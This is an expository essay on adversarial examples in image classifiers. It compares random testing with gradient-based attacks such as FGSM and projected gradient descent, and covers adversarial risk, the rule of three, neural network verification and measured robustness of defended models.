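# Adversarial examples, optimized search and verification: what random testing misses

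## Failure on a random input and failure on the worst input

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a machine-learning model fail. It is usually very close to an input that the model handles correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to a person.

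Adversarial examples show how much a test result depends on how the tester picks cases. Random testing draws cases independently from a fixed distribution and counts the failures. Guided search chooses each new case using the results of earlier cases or the model's gradients. A network can pass almost every random test and still fail on nearly every input that a guided search constructs.

### How a search finds a failing input

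A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For a neural network that reads handwritten digits, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses (784 of them in MNIST, the standard collection of digit images), and the output is a score for each of the ten digits. The network's label is the digit with the highest score. The network computes these scores using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that is small when the correct digit gets a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

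The same computation can be applied to the input. With the weights held fixed, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Someone who wants the network to fail can then change each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) searched for inputs that make deep networks fail and named them adversarial examples. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, the search used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimizer, to look for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes were too small for the eye to see. Random noise of similar size hardly affected the digit networks tested. Other networks, with different architectures or different training data, also misclassified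 many of the altered images, so the failures were not specific to one set of weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also cites Biggio and colleagues for work from 2013 and traces the wider line of research back to 2004.

That first search solved a whole optimization problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut it down to one step, the fast gradient sign method:

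$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, people can still read the digits altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A maxout network (a type built from piecewise-linear units) misclassified about 0.94% of ordinary test images and 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers on the altered images. This crude step succeeds where noise does not because an image has so many pixels to move at once.

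### Average-case risk and adversarial risk

Two formulas capture the difference between these error rates. Let $D$ be the distribution from which inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come, let $f$ be the classifier, and let $S$ be the perturbation set, meaning the changes to an input that count as allowed. A common choice for $S$ is all changes of length at most $r$. Let $N$ be a distribution of random noise over $S$. The average-case risk is the probability of failure on a random input with random noise:

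$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big]$$

The bracket equals one when the classifier is wrong and zero when it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. With the noise set to zero, this is the ordinary error rate. The adversarial risk replaces the average over changes by a maximum:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

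Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has at least one failure within its perturbation set. It is never smaller than the average-case risk, because the maximum over a set is never below the average over that set.

A toy example shows how much the two failure rates can differ. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, each with 10,000 allowed changes (counting no change as one), and the classifier labels all ten unchanged inputs correctly.

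| Input | Changes that cause a failure | Chance that a random change fails | Some change fails (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Average | 1.4 | **0.00014** | **1** |

The average-case risk is 0.00014 and the adversarial risk is 1. A tester who tries 1,000 random combinations of input and change has about an 87% chance of seeing no failure. Repairs also affect the two risks differently. If an engineer removes two of the three failures of input 5, the average-case risk drops to 0.00012 but the adversarial risk stays at 1. The adversarial risk drops to 0.9 only when the engineer removes the third failure too.

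Real models come close to this. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels and compares the sum with a threshold, the one-step method is exact, meaning that no other change within the same per-pixel limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, again with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Because the method is exact for this model, the 99% is its adversarial risk, measured on those images. No such shortcut is known for deep networks, so an attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on their adversarial risk.

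*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that adversarial risk is an ordinary expected risk in which the loss for each input is the loss under the worst allowed change. Sampling therefore still estimates the outer average over inputs well, and the difficulty is in finding the maximum for each input. Carlini and colleagues write that a few hundred or a few thousand draws are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, whereas the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly.

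The definition also depends on the choice of $S$ and assumes that no change in $S$ alters the correct label. For images, a limit on distance satisfies this assumption reasonably well. For malware detection, distance is irrelevant, and an allowed change must preserve the program's malicious behaviour.

Some researchers find the maximum too strict. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose requiring correct labels under most changes rather than all, and report better trade-offs between robustness and ordinary accuracy. With a tolerance of one failing change in a thousand, every row of the toy table would pass. This standard is reasonable for naturally occurring changes but poor when an attacker chooses the change.

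### What a clean random test establishes

Suppose $n$ independent tests produce no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, a run this clean would have probability $(1-p)^n$. The rates that keep this probability at 5% or more are those with

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication, and advised using it for $n$ above 30. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 clean trials put the rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01, and 2,995 below 0.001.

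A million clean tests lower the bound on the failure rate to 3 in a million, which is strong evidence for many purposes but doesn't rule out rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it, so its test record would almost always look the same as that of a system that never fails. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests.

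The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. *R-BED* explicitly requires independent trials from the operating distribution. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, also assume that inputs come independently from one fixed deployment distribution, and they have to extend their method when the test tasks come from a different one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works with a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If a language model answers none of them harmfully, the rule of three gives an upper bound of just under 0.6% on its harm rate. Kaur insists that this rate depends on both the model and how the tester samples the prompts, elicits answers and scores them, so it is not a property of the model itself.

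A search drastically changes the distribution of inputs. The model fails on a set of inputs $F$, its failure region. A million random tests without a failure bound $D(F)$, the probability that a draw from $D$ lands in $F$. But the inputs a search ends on follow a different distribution, $Q$, so the probability of failure under search is $Q(F)$. Even if $D(F)$ is 3 in a million, $Q(F)$ can be 1, because the search succeeds if it reaches any part of $F$.

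The further $Q$ is from $D$, the less the bound limits failures under $Q$. A weak search might draw 1,000 inputs from $D$ and keep the one with the highest loss. It ends in $F$ only if at least one of the draws was in $F$, which has probability at most 1,000 times $D(F)$, or 0.3% in this example. The guarantee therefore weakens by a factor of at most 1,000. A gradient search moves to images that $D$ would almost never produce. No such factor exists for it, so the million clean tests do not limit its probability of success.

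### From searching to proving

When a search finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. When it finds none, either there is no failure or the search was too weak, and the result does not distinguish the two. To rule failures out, one needs an argument that covers the whole perturbation set. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the statement to prove is the robustness property, that every input within $r$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$:

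$$\|x' - x\| \le r \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

The arg max operator picks the class with the highest score. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) present this as one case of a general pattern, in which any input from a given set must produce an output in another given set.

A verifier is a program that decides whether an artifact, such as a neural network, a piece of software or a mathematical proof, has a given property. A verification instance is an artifact together with the property to be checked. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between verifiers of neural networks, where each instance also has a time limit. A typical instance consists of an MNIST classifier, one image,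 a distance and a time limit in seconds.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an instance whose property is false. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. It is easy to achieve only one of these, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Definitions differ slightly in how they treat false reports of a violation. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, counts them against completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts them against soundness.

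Many practical verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs. If every output in the region gives the right label, the property holds. If some do not, the network may mislabel an allowed input, or the region may be too loose, so the verifier returns "unknown". Such a method is sound but incomplete. To make it complete, the verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces, on which the region fits more tightly, and continue until every piece has an answer, though the number of pieces may become enormous.

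The definition includes "given enough time" because a complete verifier that hits its time limit has proved nothing. A slow instance is one on which the verifier times out or runs far longer than usual. A wrong verdict is the acceptance of an instance whose property is false, which can happen even with verifiers that are sound on paper, for instance through rounding errors. The competition's scoring reflects how differently users regard the two outcomes. A correct result earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and an incorrect result loses 150.

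Search and verification together can give lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk for a set of test images. The lower bound is the share of images on which an attack succeeds. The upper bound is the share for which a sound verifier has not proved that the correct label holds throughout the perturbation set. Images that the verifier is too slow to settle widen the gap, and a verifier that wrongly reports a proof can make the upper bound too low.

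A verifier also has a failure region, the set of instances on which it is slow or wrong. Its developers know this region mainly from benchmark collections, so a good benchmark record resembles a low average-case risk. But a growing share of the networks, programs and proofs that verifiers receive are produced by optimized search, using gradients, evolution or a trained model. This search may not resemble the process that produced the benchmarks, and unlike an attack on a classifier, it may not aim for instances on which the verifier fails. What does the gap between random and searched inputs imply for verification instances produced by such a search?

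## Why a gradient finds what random noise misses

For a linear classifier, such as the logistic regression model that told threes from sevens, a short calculation gives the size of the gap between random and searched inputs. With $d$ input coordinates, the sign of the score decides between the two labels:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ the constant. The length of $w$, written $\|w\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly, a change to $x$ can make it fail only by moving the score to the other side of zero.

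### The gap for a linear classifier

A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Among all changes of a given length, the most damaging one points straight along $w$ or straight against it, depending on the sign of the score. Since $w$ is also the gradient of the score, computing the gradient gives this direction at once. A step of length $t$ along it moves the score by $t\|w\|$, so the nearest failure lies at distance

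$$\rho = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

A change of length $r$ in a random direction affects the score only through its component along $w$. The squared length $r^2$ is the sum of the squared components along $d$ perpendicular directions, and because every direction is equally likely, each squared component averages $r^2/d$. The component along $w$ is therefore typically about $r/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the score moves by about $r\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$, as often away from zero as towards it. For random noise to reach the boundary regularly, its length must be on the order of $\rho\sqrt{d}$.

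Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a precise version. They measure robustness to noise by the greatest length at which a random change flips the label with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier and any $\varepsilon$ below 1/12, the average of this length over all inputs, divided by the average distance to the boundary, lies between

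$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-12\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limits are $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$. Treating the component along $w$ as normally distributed gives a single value between them, $0.43\sqrt{d}$, because a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The same work includes a linear classifier that separates fours from fives in MNIST, where images have 784 pixels and the predicted ratio is therefore 12. On images scaled to length 1, the measured averages were 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for the worst case, also a ratio of about 12.

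### A worked example with 3,072 coordinates

A factor of 12 or 50 in length may not sound like much. It becomes enormous as a difference in probability. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance $r/2$ from the image. The tester adds Gaussian noise, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $r/\sqrt{d}$, so that the typical length of the noise is $r$. This noise looks the same from every direction, so its component along $w$ also has standard deviation $r/\sqrt{d}$. A draw crosses the boundary only if that component is at least $r/2$ in the right direction, and in standard deviations this is

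$$\frac{r/2}{r/\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2} \approx 27.7.$$

A normal variable lands that far out with probability about $10^{-169}$. A single gradient step of length $r/2$ reaches the boundary, and any longer step crosses it.

The same calculation for smaller colour images shows how quickly random testing loses its power:

| Image size | Coordinates $d$ | Distance in standard deviations | Chance that one draw crosses | Gradient step needed |
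|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.19 | $r/2$ |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 1.7 | 0.042 | $r/2$ |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 3.5 | 0.00027 | $r/2$ |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 6.9 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $r/2$ |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 13.9 | $6 \times 10^{-44}$ | $r/2$ |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 27.7 | $2 \times 10^{-169}$ | $r/2$ |

At 4 by 4 pixels, a tester needs about 3,800 random draws on average to find a failure, which is easy. At 8 by 8 it takes nearly 500 billion, and at 32 by 32 no feasible amount of computing would be enough. The chance that a draw finds a failure shrinks roughly like $e^{-d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so each extra coordinate multiplies the expected number of draws by a roughly constant factor.

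If the tester makes the noise ten times as long, the boundary is only 2.8 standard deviations away, and about one draw in 360 crosses it. But that noise is twenty times as long as the gradient step and may also spoil the image for a human viewer. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in loud noise, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) does.

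### How small changes add up

The calculation above limits the total length of the change, while Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average absolute value of the weights, and $d$ the number of pixels. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the contributions add up and the score rises by $\epsilon d \bar{w}$. For the same $\epsilon$ and $\bar{w}$, the total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

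If each pixel instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most contributions cancel. With weights of similar size, the score typically changes by about $\epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \bar{w}$. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the coordinated change moves the score by $30.7\,\bar{w}$ and the random one by about $0.55\,\bar{w}$, again a ratio of $\sqrt{d}$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

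Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks inherit this weakness from their nearly linear parts, which make them easier to train. On this view, any change with a large enough component along the gradient will cause an error, so the failures fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Training on noise should then give little protection, and it gave little in their experiments. A network trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the images that the one-step attack produced, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

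Near-linearity is probably not the whole explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points to adversarial examples where the network is far from linear, and to less linear classifiers that are no more robust.

### Curved boundaries and partial searches

A deep network's boundary can curve, which makes the flat calculation only an approximation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how curved the boundary can be while the approximation still holds. To measure curvature, they take, at each point of the boundary between two classes, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side. The smallest such radius, over all points and both sides, is $R$. The curvature is $\kappa = 1/R$, so a flat boundary has curvature zero.

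Their theorem also covers searches that are partly random. Pick $m$ directions at random and let the attacker use the best combination of them, but nothing else. With $m = 1$ the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, so this case is random noise of adjustable length. With $m = d$ the search is unrestricted. For a linear classifier, the part of $w$ that lies within the $m$ chosen directions has length of about $\|w\|\sqrt{m/d}$, so the nearest failure available to this attacker is at a distance of about

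$$\rho_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho.$$

For curved boundaries the same relation holds, up to constants and with high probability, if

$$\kappa \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2\,\rho}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

The factor $\zeta_2$ depends on $m$ and on the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. It approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

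A rough calculation explains the form of the condition. A boundary with curvature $\kappa$ departs from its flat approximation by about $\kappa t^2/2$ at a sideways distance $t$. The partial search must travel about $\rho\sqrt{d/m}$, mostly sideways, so the departure at that distance is about $\kappa\rho^2 d/(2m)$. This is small compared with $\rho$ when $\kappa$ is well below $2m/(\rho d)$, which matches the theorem's condition except for the constant.

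For $m = d/100$ in a large image, $\zeta_2$ is close to 1, so the condition requires the radius $R$ to be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The condition is far harder to meet for pure noise, where $m = 1$. With $d = 3{,}072$, $R$ must be at least 15,360 times $\zeta_2$ times that distance, and $\zeta_2$ is itself around 1,000 when $\delta = 0.05$. The theorem is therefore more useful for partial searches than for pure noise.

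Across four trained image classifiers, and for $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard conclude from this that the boundaries have low curvature. They support this conclusion with two-dimensional slices through the boundary, because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate directly in so many dimensions.

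A partial search can succeed with few dimensions. With 1% of them, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the unrestricted minimum, which may still be invisible on a large photograph. In one demonstration, the permitted changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with about 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. Adding a faint pattern of these words made the network classify a "potflower" as a "pineapple". In the worked example, where the boundary is at $r/2$ and the limit is $r$, the attacker needs $\sqrt{d/m}$ to be at most 2, which requires at least about 768 of the 3,072 dimensions.

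### A projected gradient attack, step by step

On a curved boundary the gradient at the original image may point slightly the wrong way. The usual remedy is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this projected gradient attack their standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

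Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point within the limit. This takes one random number per coordinate.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss. This forward pass costs as much as labelling one image.
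3. Work backwards through the network to obtain the slope of the loss for every coordinate. This backward pass typically costs one or two times as much as the forward pass.
4. Move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, at the cost of one addition each.
5. Pull back any coordinate that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or left the legal brightness range. This takes a few comparisons each.
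6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then run the network once more to see whether the label is wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 take nearly all the computation, and step 3 gives the attack its advantage over random testing. A single backward pass computes all 3,072 slopes for a 32 by 32 colour image. A tester who could only run the network forwards would have to nudge the coordinates one by one, which takes 3,072 extra runs for each step of the attack.

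On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. Forty steps in the same direction would move a pixel by 0.4, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they trained against 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a brightness scale up to 255. Their heaviest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, or 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. This is far fewer than the roughly $10^{169}$ draws that noise would need in the worked example.

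The attack uses restarts because the loss has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers it, and a search could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended at many different maxima, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima, though their experiments cannot rule out an isolated maximum that all the starting points missed.

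### Why the boundary lies so close

The calculation so far gives the ratio between noise and worst case, but it takes the distance $\rho$ as given and doesn't explain why $\rho$ is so small for networks that classify almost every test image correctly.

An artificial task from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard shows that a classifier can make no errors and still have a decision boundary close to the images. Every image contains one line with brightness 1, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Images with vertical lines are also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in every pixel, and those with horizontal lines are darker by $a$. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels makes no errors, but its boundary is only $\sqrt{d}\,a$ away from each image, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 50 by 50 image with $a = 0.002$, this distance is 0.1, while removing the line would change the image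 by a distance of about 7. No error-free linear classifier for this task has a larger average distance between the images and its boundary. A classifier that used the line's orientation could be much more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues believe that real photographs contain many cues like this faint brightness difference. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an allowed change can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so the network learns both kinds. To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a network assigned it some other class, then relabelled it with that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new class was chosen at random. Accuracy was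 43.7% when all images from one class were given the same wrong class, so that their visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, so the small alterations must carry information about the classes.

The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which no network can learn the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

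Another proposed explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In many such spaces, any set that holds a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point, which is called concentration of measure. If that set is the classifier's failure region, almost every input has a failure nearby. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that applies even to perfect classifiers. Suppose ten classes each evenly fill a tenth of the cube of possible images, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to each class. By the theorem's formula, at least 93% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

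But photographs do not fill the cube evenly. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 from samples. In most settings, the best robustly trained networks failed far more often than concentration alone would require. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit has to account for the labels as well as the concentration of the images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes and found that the region holding each class takes up an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rises. This undermines the theorem's assumptions, yet attacks still became easier at higher resolution. They leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible.

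Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where the geometric account can be exact. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random ones. A gradient search that never left the sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The accompanying theorem holds for every classifier. If the error rate on the inner sphere is $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

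$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. An error rate of 3 in 10 million, the most that 10 million clean draws on that sphere allow by the rule of three, permits a distance of about 0.22. To double this distance, the error rate would have to fall to about $10^{-23}$. So on the spheres, a tiny error rate is enough to put an error near almost every point.

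For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical failure region that contains 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from an image on average. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The network's errors were much closer than its error rate required, so for real images the geometric account explains their closeness only partly, at best.

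### What the √d argument does and does not need

The derivation of the $\sqrt{d}$ ratio doesn't depend on whether the boundary is close because of faint but useful features, blind spots in the weights or the geometry of the data. If $\rho$ were ten times larger, the noise needed to reach a flat boundary would also be ten times longer. These accounts do matter for whether there is any failure within the limit $r$. If the boundary in the worked example moved from $r/2$ to just beyond $r$, no permitted change could cross it, and the gradient attack would fail too.

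The explanations also differ in what they imply about defenses and about other networks. If networks share useful non-robust features, an adversarial example for one should often fool another, and training that discourages those features should help. If the cause is blind spots in a single network's weights, there is no such reason to expect the example to fool another network. On the concentric spheres, the only way to move errors much further from typical points is to make them far rarer.

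The ratio holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over the distance the noise travels and the noise favours no direction. Natural disturbances often do favour a direction. In the task with vertical and horizontal lines, the most damaging change for the linear classifier is to dim every pixel by slightly more than $a$, which a small change in lighting would do. A tester who varied the lighting would find the failure in a few tries, while one who added independent pixel noise of the same length would almost certainly miss it.

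## How large the measured gap is, and when search fails

The $\sqrt{d}$ calculation assumes a nearly flat boundary, so only experiments can show how large the gap is in real networks. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a gradient attack and a random test on the same images.

### Random noise against a single gradient

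The experiments used two-class tasks, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, drawn from three image collections: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. A separate network was trained for each pair of classes. The attack computed one gradient per image, tried 256 step lengths in that direction and kept the shortest that flipped the label. For every image that the attack broke, the noise test drew 2,000 random changes with lengths of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the successful attack, and counted the image as broken if any of them flipped its label. The experiments also included two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19.

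The table shows the results on test images. For the two-class tasks the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Images | Accuracy | Broken by the attack | Of these, broken by noise 2× as long | 5× as long | 10× as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
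| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise twice as long as the attack almost never exposed the failure. Noise ten times as long often did in the two-class tasks, but it is not subtle. In the aeroplane-or-cat task, the average successful attack had a length of 1.21, so noise ten times as long changes a typical brightness value by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even at this strength, most draws left the label unchanged. For one cat picture that the noise could break, 4.15% of draws flipped the label, and for one aeroplane picture 0.2% did. The ImageNet networks resisted noise best. The geometric argument would suggest this, because ImageNet images have 150,528 coordinates and CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072.

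Sutton and colleagues also proved a theorem about this setting. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance $\epsilon$ from an image with $n$ coordinates, and a tester draws random changes uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image. The probability that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The chance of detecting the failure at random shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, as in the worked example with Gaussian noise. Further theorems cover two classes of data that each fill a ball, whose centres are slightly apart. As the number of coordinates grows, it becomes almost certain that the classifier labels a random input correctly, and that some small change can flip the label but random noise will not.

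The measured networks were more sensitive to noise than the formula allows. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula limits the chance that a draw causes a misclassification to about one in ten million. With 2,000 draws per image, at most one image in 5,000 should then be misclassified, but 41% were. One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction, so the boundary may be closer than the attack's length suggests. Curvature could also contribute. The theorem explains why noise is a poor test but does not predict real failure rates.

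The gap disappears in the special case where the two classes touch, with no margin between them. Typical inputs then lie so close to the boundary that noise pushes them across it with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the number of coordinates grows. A small margin between the data and the boundary therefore hides the failures from random tests.

### The best defended classifiers

The networks in these experiments had no defence. The most studied defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers.

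The best CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. When the attacks may change each brightness value by up to 8 of 255 steps, its accuracy falls to 75.28%. The best ImageNet model scores 78.80% on unaltered photographs and 62.12% under attack, with a limit of 4 steps. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the best model drops from 75.13% to 44.78% with a limit of 8 steps. All three models date from 2024, and as of July 2026 the leaderboard had no newer entry.

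These scores are an improvement. Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rises roughly fourfold, from 6.4% to 24.7%. The error rate of the undefended digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked rose almost a hundredfold, though on different images and with a larger perturbation limit. The 98 models in the same CIFAR-10 ranking average only 53.44% accuracy under attack. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images than the best classifiers without adversarial training, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

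The score depends on how hard the attacker searches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy for robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images under two attacks, both with a limit of 4 steps. For each of eleven models, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step projected gradient attack. AutoAttack therefore found failures that the gradient attack missed.

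### Agents that drive and play games

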